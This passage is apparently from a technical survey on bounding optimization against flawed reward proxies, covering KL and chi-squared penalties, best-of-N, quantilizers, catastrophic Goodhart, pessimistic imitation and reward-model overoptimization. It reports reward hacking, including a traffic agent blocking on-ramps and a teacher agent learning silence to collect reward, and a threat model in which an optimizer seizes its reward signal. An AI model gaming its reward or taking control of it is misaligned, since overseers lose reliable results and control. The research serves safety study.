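This is the exponential rule from the earlier example with a million outcomes and one wrong score, where the optimization strength λ was 1/β.

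*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) calls the KL penalty the industry standard in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The 2026 textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* still includes the penalty in its description of RLHF.

### Best-of-N

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, describe best-of-N as one of the most widely used ways to improve a model's answers without retraining it. They say frontier developers use such methods throughout the later stages of training, and cite DeepSeek's R1 as an example.

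Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, work out the exact probability of each answer. Let F(y) be the chance that one reference answer scores no higher than y, and F⁻(y) the chance that it scores strictly lower. If no two answers have the same score, best-of-N returns y when all N draws score no higher than y but not all of them score lower, so

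P(y) = F(y)^N − F⁻(y)^N.

The probability that best-of-N selects y is never more than N × D(y), because y can be selected only if at least one of the N draws is y. Best-of-10 therefore makes no answer more than ten times as likely as it was under D, which is the same cap as for a quantilizer with q = 0.1.

The KL divergence of best-of-N is at most

log N − (N − 1)/N,

or 1.40 nats for N = 10, 3.62 for N = 100 and 5.91 for N = 1,000. To see where the formula comes from, suppose the model practically never gives the same answer twice. An answer that outscores a fraction u of the reference's answers then becomes N u^(N−1) times as likely. The average of log u over the winners is −1/N, so the average of the logarithm of that ratio is log N − (N − 1)/N.

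Beirami and colleagues showed that the formula, which researchers had often treated as exact, is only an upper limit on the true divergence. If the model has two equally likely answers, the true divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula's value keeps growing as N increases.

The cap applies to the sampling procedure itself. Some developers train a new model to imitate the winning samples, as Meta did with Llama 2 according to Beirami and colleagues, and that model may exceed the cap.

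### An average and a cap

A KL limit restricts an average, so a system can make a few answers enormously more likely as long as it changes the rest only slightly. Suppose the reference produces bad outcomes once in a million tries. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 produces them at most once in 100,000 tries, and its KL divergence from the reference is log 10, or 2.3 nats. Another system with that same KL limit could produce bad outcomes about 20 percent of the time.

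To check this, consider a system that produces bad outcomes with probability 0.2, 200,000 times the reference probability, and otherwise behaves like the reference. The natural logarithm of 200,000 is 12.2, and weighting it by 0.2 gives 2.44 nats. The other four fifths of the system's behavior is slightly less likely than under the reference, which subtracts 0.18 nats. The total is 2.26 nats, just within the budget.

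To guarantee at most one bad outcome in 100,000 with a KL budget, a designer would have to set it at about 0.000014 nats, which leaves almost no room to optimize.

The chi-squared divergence is a compromise between the two. It averages the density ratio itself rather than its logarithm, and subtracts 1:

χ²(P‖D) = Σ P(y) × P(y)/D(y) − 1.

Large ratios therefore count for much more. For each measure, the table shows how far the quantilizer with q = 0.1 is from its reference and how often another system at the same distance could produce the one-in-a-million outcomes.

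| What the designer limits | Value for the quantilizer | Highest possible chance of a bad outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Largest density ratio | 10 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Chi-squared divergence | 9 | 0.3 percent |
| KL divergence | 2.3 nats | 20 percent |

All three belong to the Rényi divergences, a family with an adjustable order. Order 1 is the KL divergence, order 2 is log(1 + χ²), and as the order goes to infinity, the divergence approaches the logarithm of the largest density ratio. A higher order gives more weight to the answers whose probability has risen most. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses this family to study limits on training.

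The figures in the table are worst cases, because a system limited to 2.3 nats of KL divergence will use it to make bad outcomes more likely only if they score highly enough on the proxy to justify the divergence.

### Heavy-tailed errors

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, ask when a KL penalty can make up for a faulty reward model. They write the proxy score as U = V + X, where V is the true value and X is the error. The answer depends on how often very large errors occur. The error is heavy-tailed if Pr(X > x) falls more slowly than any exponential, so that e^(tx) × Pr(X > x) goes to infinity as x grows, for every positive t. Otherwise it is light-tailed.

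If the reference model's proxy scores are heavy-tailed, then for any target score S, however high, and any KL budget ε, however small, some model satisfies

E[U] > S and KL < ε.

If a reference answer has a 1/x³ chance of scoring above x, for x of at least 1, the average score is 1.5 and the chance of a score above a million is one in 10¹⁸. Raising that chance to one in 10,000, with everything else unchanged, increases the average score to about 150, but the KL divergence is only 0.003 nats. If the chance of a score above x were instead e^(−x), the same change would give a KL divergence of about 100 nats.

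The new model behaves like the reference 9,999 times out of 10,000, so if true value is light-tailed, the average true value barely changes. The proxy score rises dramatically, but the model is no more useful than before, which Kwa and colleagues call "catastrophic Goodhart". The theorem doesn't determine what the other 1 in 10,000 answers are like, and they could be harmless nonsense.

A chi-squared limit would rule this model out, because its chi-squared divergence is about 10 billion. Zhang and colleagues prove that limiting a divergence of any order above 1 keeps the average score bounded for a wide class of heavy tails, those that fall off like e^(−x^θ) with θ below 1. Capping every density ratio also bounds the average score. With a cap of 10, the average in this example couldn't exceed 15.

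Kwa and colleagues find a much better outcome when the error is light-tailed and independent of true value. If true value is also light-tailed and has no upper limit, its expected value E[V] goes to infinity as the penalty weight β shrinks to zero, so relaxing the penalty keeps improving the model.

They prove similar results for a system that picks at random among all answers scoring at least t, which amounts to a quantilizer whose q shrinks as t rises. If the error's tail is heavy, and sufficiently heavier than that of true value, then

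E[V | X + V ≥ t] → E[V],

so extreme selection ends up no better than no selection. If the error's tail is light enough, true value rises without limit instead. Both results assume that error and value are independent. The quantilizer's limit on harm still holds when the error is heavy-tailed, but a very small q brings no benefit in return.

### Errors that depend on value

The independence assumption matters a great deal, and Kwa and colleagues think real reward models violate it. In their counterexample, true value follows a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The proxy is exact for answers worth less than −1 or more than 1, and adds noise with a standard deviation of 2 to those in between. The noise is light-tailed and averages zero at every level of true value. But an answer that scores 10 is almost certainly a middling one with lucky noise, since an answer truly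 worth 10 is far rarer. However hard the system selects, it ends up with answers worth at most 1. (Kwa and colleagues give the limit as 0. It is actually 1, because the better of the middling answers need less luck, but their point stands.)

When error depends on true value, selecting on the proxy can also be worse than not selecting at all. El-Mhamdi and Hoang describe a case in which errors have thicker tails when true value is lower, and optimization drives true value down without limit. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* contains a milder case, in which large errors go with low true value and optimization pushes true value to its minimum. If true value and error follow a joint normal distribution, even a correlated one, and true value varies more than error, optimizing the proxy keeps increasing true value.

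### What real reward models look like

Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, one based on Pythia 1.4B and one called Starling 7B-alpha. They used each to score 30,000 random token strings, and also used Starling to score 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model. The distributions of the Pythia scores and of Starling's scores for the Llama texts looked roughly like bell curves, which have light tails. The shape of the distribution of Starling's scores for random strings was ambiguous.

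Since sampling rarely reaches the extremes, they also searched for strings that Starling would score as highly as possible. The best one was so improbable that a model using it 1 percent of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 nats, and its average score would rise by less than 0.03. Unlike in the heavy-tailed example, a large divergence would produce only a small gain. But the search covered a tiny fraction of the possible strings, and other kinds of reward, such as financial returns, which are heavy-tailed, may behave differently. A developer could cap a trading agent's reward to make it light-tailed, but the agent would then treat a large loss and a ruinous one the same.

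Zhang and colleagues agree that open reward models often look light-tailed on ordinary prompts. That is less reassuring than it sounds, because a light-tailed error can still do harm when it depends on true value. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) gives a simple version for questions with right and wrong answers. Suppose the scores of right answers follow a bell curve with mean μ_c and standard deviation σ_c, and those of wrong answers follow another with μ_w and σ_w. If right answers score higher on average but wrong ones vary more, best-of-N improves at first and then gets worse. The highest-scoring wrong answer catches up with the highest-scoring right one at roughly

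N = exp[(μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²)].

If the means for right and wrong answers differ by 1, and the standard deviations are 1 for right answers and 1.25 for wrong ones, the turning point is near 3,000 samples. Raising the standard deviation for wrong answers to 1.5 lowers the turning point to about 7 samples.

Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, looked for such failures in 65 combinations of 13 reward models and five tasks, with 32 answers to each prompt. In six combinations, all on the same code-writing task, the answers in the top eighth by score were worse than the average answer. With the Eurus-RM-7B reward model, accuracy was highest at N = 2 and had fallen by 5.9 percentage points at N = 32. With three other reward models, accuracy fell as soon as N exceeded 1, and the losses reached 17.1 points for InternLM2-7B and 16.5 for a 7-billion-parameter Starling model.

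Failures were therefore rare in this test, but the test stopped at 32 samples. Gui and colleagues prove that best-of-N depends mainly on the top 1/N of the scores. A fault confined to the top 1 in 10,000 scores can lower accuracy by at most about 0.3 percentage points at N = 32, but by as much as 63 points at N = 10,000. A developer who sees steady improvement up to 32 samples can't assume that it will continue.

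Maier, Maier and David (2025) conclude in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that developers of general-purpose AI need a principled limit on optimization, because it is generally hard to find in advance the point where a proxy fails. A cap on density ratios is one candidate, since its guarantee doesn't depend on knowing that point. But the designer still has to know how much hidden harm the reference distribution does.

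### Chi-squared limits and pessimistic sampling

A chi-squared penalty also changes the form of the best solution. Suppose the system maximizes E_P[M] − (β/2)χ²(P‖D). The solution is

P(y) = D(y) × max(0, (M(y) − λ)/β),

where λ is a threshold that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Answers that score below the threshold disappear, and above it the density ratio rises in a straight line instead of exponentially. If scores lie between 0 and 1 and β is 0.1, no answer can become more than 11 times as likely. The corresponding limit for a KL penalty with the same β is about 22,000.

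The difference is large in the world with a million outcomes and one wrong score.

| β | Chance of the worthless outcome, KL penalty | Chance of the worthless outcome, chi-squared penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 1 in 3,400 | 1 in 140,000 |
| 0.01 | 4 percent | 1 in 83,000 |
| 0.005 | 99.9 percent | 1 in 45,000 |

In all three rows, the chi-squared penalty also gives an expected true value of 0.90, nearly the highest possible. It can still fail if the designer sets β low enough, but the worthless outcome becomes certain only when β falls to one ten-millionth.

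Huang and colleagues use this penalty to fix best-of-N. They measure a reward model's error by ε, the square root of its average squared error on the reference model's answers. Because best-of-N makes no answer more than N times as likely, the average squared error on the answers it picks is at most Nε², so the average error is at most ε√N. If ε is 0.01, this bound is 0.1 for 100 samples and 1 for 10,000, and a bound of 1 is useless when rewards range from 0 to 1. They prove that in some cases the loss does grow at about this rate.

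Drawing more samples thus has two effects that the designer can't separate. It makes a good answer more likely to be among the candidates, and it also makes a badly overrated one more likely to be there. Their alternative, which they call inference-time pessimism, uses one setting for each:

1. Draw N answers from the reference model and score them.
2. Use the scores to estimate the threshold λ for the chosen β.
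3. Go through a set of reference answers one at a time, accepting each with a probability proportional to how far its score exceeds the threshold.
4. Return the first answer accepted, or an ordinary reference answer if none is.

Here β determines how strongly the system favors high scores, and extra samples only make the procedure more accurate. Once N is large enough for the chosen β, the guarantee no longer weakens as N grows. With the best β, the loss is proportional to ε, and no method can do better in general. Best-of-N can lose an amount proportional to ε^(2/3), even with the best N. If ε is 0.001, these losses are 0.001 and 0.01, ignoring other factors. Choosing the best β requires knowing roughly how accurate the reward model is and how well the reference covers good answers.

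The same approach is much less practical with a KL penalty, since the number of samples grows exponentially with 1/β.

Huang and colleagues compared the two methods using up to 8,192 samples per question. The table shows the percentage change in accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, relative to the reference model, Phi-3-Mini.

| Reward model | Parameters | Best-of-N | Pessimistic sampling |
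|---|---|---|---|
| OASST | 1.4 billion | −5.6 | +0.9 |
| GEMMA-RM | 2 billion | +4.1 | +5.6 |
| LLAMA-RM | 3 billion | +12.1 | +12.0 |
| ARMO-RM | 7 billion | +13.1 | +12.4 |

With the smallest reward model, best-of-N did worse than the reference, but pessimistic sampling did not. With the two largest, pessimistic sampling made no real difference. Results were similar on harder mathematics problems and on a test of mathematics and chemistry knowledge, and many of the differences were not statistically significant. Huang and colleagues reported pessimistic sampling at its best β but kept N fixed for best-of-N, which favors their method. They suspect that right-or-wrong questions suit best-of-N unusually well, and expect a larger gap when graders check whole proofs rather than final answers.

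### Correlated proxies

Laidlaw and colleagues make a weaker assumption, that the proxy correlates with true reward in the situations the reference system visits. They define reward hacking as optimizing such a proxy and getting less true reward than the reference system does. In a traffic simulation, for example, average speed is a good proxy for short commutes as long as everybody drives normally. But a system that maximized average speed used its cars to block the on-ramps, which kept the highway moving while everybody on the ramps waited.

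Let ρ be the correlation, and measure gains over the reference in standard deviations. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that

true gain ≥ (1/ρ) × [proxy gain − √((1 − ρ²)χ²)].

The designer can estimate everything on the right-hand side, so she can check whether the proxy gain is large enough to guarantee a true gain. For example, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 has a chi-squared divergence of 99. If proxy scores are normally distributed, its average score is about 2.67 standard deviations above the reference's. With a correlation of 0.99, the true gain must be at least 1.27 standard deviations. With a correlation of 0.9, the expression is negative, so it doesn't guarantee any true gain.

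This is compatible with El-Mhamdi and Hoang's finding that selecting the top 1 percent safely can require a correlation of 0.99995. They assumed heavy-tailed errors and asked when further selection stops helping. A system can be past that point and still do better than its reference.

The theorem covers both the situations a system ends up in and what it does in each one. RLHF normally penalizes differences from the reference in the choice of action, but small differences can add up, as they did with the six trades that crashed a market. In a simulation of diabetes care, the proxy gave too much weight to the cost of insulin. A system that gave slightly less insulin at each step stayed close to the reference in its actions, yet the patients' blood sugar went far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore limit how far the system's states and actions over time diverge from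 the reference's. They can't calculate this divergence directly, so they estimate it using a second network trained to tell the two systems' behavior apart.

The table shows the median true reward over five training runs. Higher is better, so a smaller negative number is an improvement.

| Task | Reference | No limit | KL limit on actions | KL limit on states and actions | Chi-squared limit on states and actions |
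|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.25 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic policy | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.73 | −11.17 |
| Diabetes care (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −48.9 | −47.6 |
| Watering tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 6.86 | 9.17 |

Every limit prevented the collapse that came from optimizing the proxy freely. In diabetes care, limiting states made far more difference than switching from KL to chi-squared, and limiting only actions brought no improvement over the reference. Laidlaw and colleagues used the true reward to choose the strength of each limit. A designer usually can't measure that reward, so these results are a best case for each limit.

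They also tried the two penalties on a language model, using a larger reward model in place of true reward. The reference scored 16.37, and training without a penalty reduced this to 9.16. Training with the KL penalty raised the reference's score to 16.81, and training with the chi-squared penalty raised it to 16.94. The runs with the KL penalty had a standard deviation of 0.27, so the 0.13 difference between the penalties is too small to show that developers should switch to chi-squared.

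A chatbot that answers a single prompt has no later states to reach, so limiting its actions is equivalent to limiting the states it visits. This is no longer true once a model holds long conversations or uses tools.

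## When the reference distribution is itself a learned model

A KL penalty or a quantilizer keeps a system close to a reference distribution, which designers trust because it describes what people do. Nobody can write down what people would do in every situation, so the reference is usually a language model trained to imitate them. *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows that a system can stay close to such a model and still do things that the people the model imitates would never do.

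### Close to the model but far from the people

Suppose a person never presses a certain button, a model of that person presses it with probability 0.005, and a system behaves exactly like the model. The system's KL divergence from the model is 0, and the person's divergence from it is about 0.005 nats. But the system's divergence from the person is infinite, because the system sometimes presses the button and the person never does. Cohen and colleagues give this counterexample, which works for any nonzero error in the model, however small.

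Pressing a button once in 200 tries may not matter much, but the error becomes dangerous when a system optimizes. Suppose people would take some harmful action once in a trillion tries, but the model gives it a probability of 1 in 10,000. A system that takes the action every time is only 9.2 nats from the model, so a limit of 10 nats allows it. Quantilizers have the same problem. With q = 0.01, a quantilizer that samples from the model can take the action up to 1 percent of the time, compared with at most once in ten billion tries if it samples from people's actual behavior.

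Imitation training does little to remove this kind of error. It reduces KL(people‖model), which averages over what people do, so it heavily penalizes a model for giving low probability to something people often do, but barely penalizes it for giving a little probability to something they never do. Safety depends on KL(system‖people), which averages over what the system does.

### Why more data barely helps

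The main theorem concerns an idealized predictor called Solomonoff induction, which treats every computer program as a possible account of how people choose their actions. A program n bits long starts with a weight of 2⁻ⁿ, so simpler accounts start with more weight. The predictor updates the weights as it observes people, and its forecast is the weighted average of the programs' forecasts.

Now take an event E that has never happened before, such as the calendar reaching a certain year. The proof runs as follows:

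1. Take any program that predicts people's actions. Write an altered version that makes the same predictions until E happens, and then predicts that people will pursue the agent's reward almost as well as anyone could.
2. The altered version needs extra code to recognize E, compute the reward and search for a good policy. Call the extra length Δ bits.
3. The altered version therefore starts with at least 2^(−Δ) times the weight of the original.
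4. Both versions make the same predictions until E happens, so no amount of earlier data changes this ratio.
5. Every program has an altered version, so when E happens, the altered versions together hold at least 2^(−Δ) of the total weight.
6. The predictor therefore gives every course of action at least 2^(−Δ) times the probability that the reward-seeking policy gives it. The policy's KL divergence from the predictor is at most Δ bits, or about 0.69Δ nats.

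This bound covers the agent's entire remaining life. If Δ is 200 bits, switching to reward-seeking uses at most 139 nats of the agent's budget, whether it then takes a thousand actions or a billion. The agent can also imitate people until E happens, which uses none of the budget, and save all of it for afterward.

The extra length is

Δ = K(E) + K(U) + K(s) + d,

where K is the length of the shortest program that computes something, U is the reward function, and d is a constant for the code that joins the pieces. The number s tells the search when to stop. It equals the target reward times the probability that the predictor gave to the history so far. That probability may be astronomically small, but rounding the target gives s a short description. (Writing down an exponent of a trillion takes only about 40 bits.)

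More training data does not solve the problem, because there are always more simple events that haven't happened yet. After a billion time steps, for example, the trillionth step is yet to come, and it is very easy to describe. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that grows without limit. They compare this to self-driving cars, which keep encountering new road conditions despite enormous datasets.

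The theorem shows that a reward-seeking policy fits within a modest budget. Such a policy is harmful only if getting near-maximal reward is harmful, for example because the surest way to get it is to seize control of the reward signal. The theorem also applies to an ideal predictor that no computer can run, and real networks may generalize differently.

Even the ideal predictor gives the switch a tiny probability, so sampling from it would almost never produce the switch. An optimizer under a KL limit can still find it. With Δ at 200 bits, a system with a budget of 4.6 nats could switch about 3 percent of the time. If the predictor gives the switch a probability near 2^(−200), a quantilizer with q = 0.01 will effectively never make it, because it can raise the probability of any outcome by at most a factor of 100.

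Other measures of distance can be worse than KL. Cohen and colleagues also consider a limit on total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities two policies give to any event. Under that limit, only reward-maximizing actions become more likely, even if the reference is a perfect copy of a trusted person.

### A teacher that learned to say nothing

Cohen and colleagues tested part of this argument on the language model Mixtral-8x7B, which had not yet been trained to be a helpful assistant. Mixtral wrote both sides of a conversation between a teacher and a student. The researchers then trained an agent to write the teacher's lines. After each student reply, the agent received a reward between 0 and 1 based on how positive a second network rated the reply. The agent had a KL budget of either 10 or 20 nats for the whole conversation, measured from the original Mixtral.

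With 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. When the teacher is silent, the student usually is too, and an empty reply counts as neutral, which earns 0.5. Silence also uses very few tokens, so the agent could fit many of these exchanges into a 256-token conversation, and it even switched from double to single spacing to fit in more. It used most of its nats at the start, because after a few empty lines Mixtral itself predicted more of them, and continuing used almost none. With 10 nats, the agent couldn't force the silence but still used most of its budget trying to, with moderate success.

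GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model, then compared pairs of transcripts. The table shows how often it chose the first of each pair.

| Pair | "Better" | "More complex/unpredictable" |
|---|---|---|
| Original Mixtral and 10-nat agent | 84.7% | 71.0% |
| Original Mixtral and 20-nat agent | 88.7% | 96.0% |
| 10-nat agent and 20-nat agent | 82.3% | 85.7% |

Doubling the length of the conversations with the same total budget halved the divergence allowed per token, but did not make the agent behave more normally. Empty replies were about as common as before with a budget of 10 nats, and more common with 20. A developer who watches only the average divergence per token could therefore miss the change, and Cohen and colleagues recommend watching the total.

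They also argue that the agent was further from real conversations than from Mixtral. If 10 nats is enough to make a behavior certain, Mixtral must give that behavior a probability of at least about 1 in 22,000. They doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who keeps answering remarks like "I didn't want to bother you" with silence. This is a guess, though, and Mixtral's training text may include many broken transcripts.

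The experiment supports the claim that an optimizer can cheaply push an imitator into a simple behavior that people rarely show. It doesn't test whether maximizing reward is simple in general, which the theorem needs, because silence is simple whether or not it earns reward. Nor did the agent wait for a new event or do anything worse than be rude. The experiment also used one model, one faulty reward and six successful training runs. (Cohen and colleagues discarded a seventh because the agent had learned to earn much less reward.)

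### Taking the lowest plausible probability

The proposed remedy is to make the reference deliberately too narrow, using an imitator from *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021). The imitator keeps every model of the person that is still plausible and gives each action the lowest probability that any of those models assigns it. These probabilities usually add up to less than 1, and the remainder is the probability that the imitator asks the person what to do.

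Suppose two models of a customer service worker fit the data equally well.

| Action | First model | Second model | Average | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer the question | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.60 |
| Ask for more details | 0.29 | 0.40 | 0.345 | 0.29 |
| Delete the account | 0.01 | 0 | 0.005 | 0 |
| Ask the worker | | | | 0.11 |

If the reference is the average of the models' probabilities, a system could delete the account every time, using 5.3 nats of its budget. If the reference instead takes the lowest probability the models give each action, no finite budget is enough. Taking the lowest probability resembles taking the closure of a set of examples, which contains only what every rule that fits the examples accepts. If the second model is wrong and the worker would sometimes delete an account for good reason, the system has to ask before deleting it.

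Let T(y) be the probability that the trusted person would produce a sequence of actions y, and L(y) the product of the lowest plausible probabilities of its steps. If the true model of the person is among the plausible ones, then L(y) ≤ T(y) for every y. For any system P,

KL(P‖L) − KL(P‖T) = Σ P(y) log(T(y)/L(y)) ≥ 0,

because no term in the sum is negative. A system within a given budget of L is therefore within the same budget of the person. If the person would never do something, L gives it a probability of 0, and a system with a finite budget never does it either.

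The proof works only if the true model stays on the list of plausible models. The imitator ranks the models by weight and keeps each one whose weight is at least α times the combined weight of that model and all those ranked above it. If α is less than δ times the true model's starting weight, the true model stays on the list forever with probability at least 1 − δ. For a starting weight of one in a million and a 1 percent risk, α must be below 10⁻⁸. The designer has to guess the starting weight, and a lower α keeps more wrong models on the list, so the imitator asks more questions.

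This fixes the reference distribution but not the KL limit, which can still allow a rare harm to become much more common. Capping each action's probability would fix that too. If P(y) ≤ L(y)/q, then P(y) ≤ T(y)/q, which is the quantilizer's guarantee relative to the person's distribution rather than a model's.

In a simulation, the imitator took over from a travel agent who chose restaurants for three fussy clients. It considered 531,441 models of how the agent chose. A client would quit after receiving recommendations that clearly didn't fit, but none did in 20 runs of 32,768 time steps. The imitator asked for help about 487 times per run. Clients wanted a recommendation in about three eighths of the steps, so it asked for help in about 4 percent of those steps.

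The theoretical guarantee is much weaker than this. It bounds the expected sum of the cubed probabilities of asking, and with the simulation's settings and equal starting weights, that bound is about 10⁵⁰. Even a finite sum doesn't guarantee a finite number of questions. If the probability of asking at step t is 1/√t, the sum of the cubes is finite, but the imitator asks about 2,000 questions in the first million steps and never stops asking.

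### Pessimism about the world

In *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, Cohen and Hutter (2020) had earlier applied similar caution to models of the world. Their agent keeps its most probable models, taking just enough for their combined probability to reach a threshold β. It chooses the policy whose worst-case expected reward across those models is highest. It lets a trusted mentor choose instead when the mentor seems likely to do much better, or when every option is worthless in the worst case.

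A sufficiently pessimistic agent probably never causes an event that has not happened before, even if nobody can describe that event in advance. Suppose the agent's list of world models includes one that matches the real world until a new event E happens, and then gives zero reward forever. No data can count against this model before E happens. In the worst case, then, the agent would get no reward after causing E, so it does something else or asks for help.

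The theorem about reward-seeking imitators also depends on hypotheses that match the truth until something new happens. An optimizer held close to an average of many hypotheses can exploit the few that allow what it wants, whereas an agent that plans for the worst case has to satisfy the hypotheses that rule it out.

The chance that the agent ever causes E for the first time is at most

(1 − β)/(c × w),

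where w is the true model's starting weight and c is the weight of the altered model relative to the true one. If w is one in a thousand and c is one in a million, keeping this risk below 1 percent requires 1 − β to be below 10⁻¹¹. An agent that covers 95 percent of its beliefs has no useful guarantee here. The events must also be simple enough for the agent's models to detect.

The agent eventually earns at least as much reward as the mentor, and the probability that it asks the mentor falls to zero. It can also outperform the mentor. If the mentor chooses heads or tails by flipping a fair coin, and heads gives twice as much reward as tails, the agent learns to choose heads more than half the time. But the agent's pessimism, which prevents new kinds of disaster, also keeps it from finding new kinds of success unless the mentor takes the first step.

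### What asking for help costs

An agent that asks for help too rarely may have to guess in situations where a mistake could be fatal. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) prove in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Continuous Spaces by Asking for Help* that, in general, an agent either keeps asking at a constant rate or is almost certain to cause a catastrophe eventually. This holds even when the agent has only two actions and its situations are drawn at random from a line.

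Their proof divides the line into many sections, each with its own correct action, so the agent learns nothing about the other sections from an answer in one. If the agent asks rarely, it never asks in most sections and has to guess there. Each wrong guess adds only a small chance of catastrophe, but over a long enough time the total probability approaches 1.

The result is better if the mentor follows a reasonably simple rule, because the agent can then come close to the mentor's safety while the rate of questions falls toward zero. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends this to agents that must also earn reward. Its agent asks for help whenever a situation is too far from any it has asked about before, and it doesn't need to assign probabilities to all possible models.

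The number of questions can still be very large. If n numbers describe each situation, the limit on questions over T steps grows like T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)). Ignoring other factors, that is about 32,000 questions in a million steps when n is 1, and about 530,000 when n is 10. The agent starts with no data, so examples collected in advance could reduce the number a lot. The agent also needs a perfect measure of how unfamiliar each situation is, and detectors of unfamiliar images are far from perfect. Plaut and colleagues say their algorithm is not ready for practical use.

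Like a quantilizer, a system held close to the pessimistic imitator gives up plans that people would never produce. A commenter in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, a LessWrong discussion of the 2024 paper, pointed out that people can recognize a cure for malaria as a success even if they would never have taken the steps that led to it.

Cohen and colleagues accept much of this. They expect their method's performance to be somewhat superhuman and not catastrophic, rather than the best possible.

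### Attempts at a practical version

Nobody knows how to compute the pessimistic imitator for a large language model, because it requires a weight for every plausible model of the people it imitates. Cohen and colleagues suggest that a group of separately trained models might stand in for all of these. They are reluctant to rely on such a group where a catastrophe is possible, unless there is a strong argument that it covers all the important possibilities.

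*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) uses a similar idea to decide which actions to block. For each proposed action, the method multiplies each theory's probability of being right by the probability of harm it predicts. It then takes the theory with the highest product and uses that theory's probability of harm as a cautious estimate of the risk. Suppose one theory has a 90 percent chance of being right and puts the risk at 0.1 percent, while another has a 10 percent chance and puts it at 50 percent. The average risk is about 5 percent, but the second theory has the higher product, so the cautious estimate is 50 percent. With enough independent data, this estimate is at least as high as the true risk, provided that the true theory is among those considered. The proof doesn't show how much data is enough, and the method still needs approximate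 probabilities for all the theories.

The closest practical relative of the pessimistic imitator avoids such weights altogether. Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, assume that at least s out of k models are safe, without knowing which ones. Their method draws an answer from a randomly chosen model and accepts it with probability

(average of the s lowest probabilities) / (average of all k probabilities).

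Suppose two of three models are safe. If the models give an answer probabilities of 0.02, 0.03 and 0.04, the method accepts it 83 percent of the time. If one model has a hidden flaw and gives a harmful answer a probability of 0.3, while the others give it 0, the method never accepts it. After R rejections, the method declines to answer. Under any definition of harm, the chance that it gives a harmful answer is at most R times the average chance for the s safest models, where s is the number assumed safe (two in this example).

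The method works only if the safe models often give similar probabilities to the same answers, and Kalai and colleagues warn that even harmless language models may overlap very little. With an overlap of 1 percent and R = 100, the method declines to answer 37 percent of the time, and its limit on risk is already 100 times the safe models' risk. Kalai and colleagues tested the method on artificial distributions and image generation. A follow-up, *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025), reduces refusals by flipping a coin after the last rejection and sometimes returning one of the rejected answers that came closest to acceptance.

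Comparing models also can't remove an error they all share. Language models learn from much of the same text, so they may all give some probability to the same simple behavior that people would never show. If every model gives a 1 in 20,000 chance that a teacher stays silent, taking the lowest probability changes nothing, and a system can still stay silent within a budget of 10 nats.

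## Learned rewards on unfamiliar outcomes, and the effect of penalising unfamiliarity

A reference distribution limits what a system does but doesn't correct the faulty score. A designer can also correct the score by lowering it for outcomes unlike those the reward model was trained on. The corrected score is under-inclusive because it rules out some good outcomes merely for being unfamiliar, but unfamiliar bad outcomes should no longer score too high. This has worked in small experiments, but it can't help with familiar outcomes that the reward model scores wrongly.

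### Reward models away from their training data

Developers usually train a reward model on pairs of answers, each labelled with the answer people preferred. The labels don't include the reasons for the preference, so the model may learn to reward the wrong feature. Suppose the training answers had between 50 and 300 words, and longer ones were steadily better. A reward model that scores answers in proportion to their length will give a 3,000-word answer ten times the score of a 300-word one. No training pair contradicts this, because none included an answer longer than 300 words.

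Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how much damage such errors do. Because human judgments are expensive, they used a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model in place of humans. The gold model labeled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained smaller proxy reward models on most of those labels. They then optimized a language model against each proxy. The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell.

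Write d for the square root of the KL divergence from the original model, and R for the gain in gold score. The results fit two formulas:

Best-of-N: R = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

Here α measures how fast the gold score climbs at first, and β measures how fast the proxy's errors offset that climb. Under the first formula, the gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and falls to zero at d = α/β, which is twice the distance, or four times the KL divergence. Under the second formula, the gain falls to zero at about 7.4 times the KL divergence of the peak. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using results for N up to 1,000, then tested its predictions up to N = 60,000. The predictions held up well.

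Random noise in the proxy would normally slow the improvement without reversing it. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute the fall mainly to extremal Goodhart, in which optimization moves the answers away from those the reward model was trained on. Larger proxies had a smaller β. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did barely better than chance.

More data helps, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, analyze a model in which the quality of each answer is an independent draw from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. Comparing two answers then gives no information about a third. With M comparisons and a KL budget of K nats, no method can gain more than

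σ √(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

where p is the fraction of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Once K passes roughly log(pM), further optimization can't add anything and may do harm. Ignoring p, doubling the achievable gain requires raising the number of comparisons to the fourth power, for example from 1,000 to a trillion.

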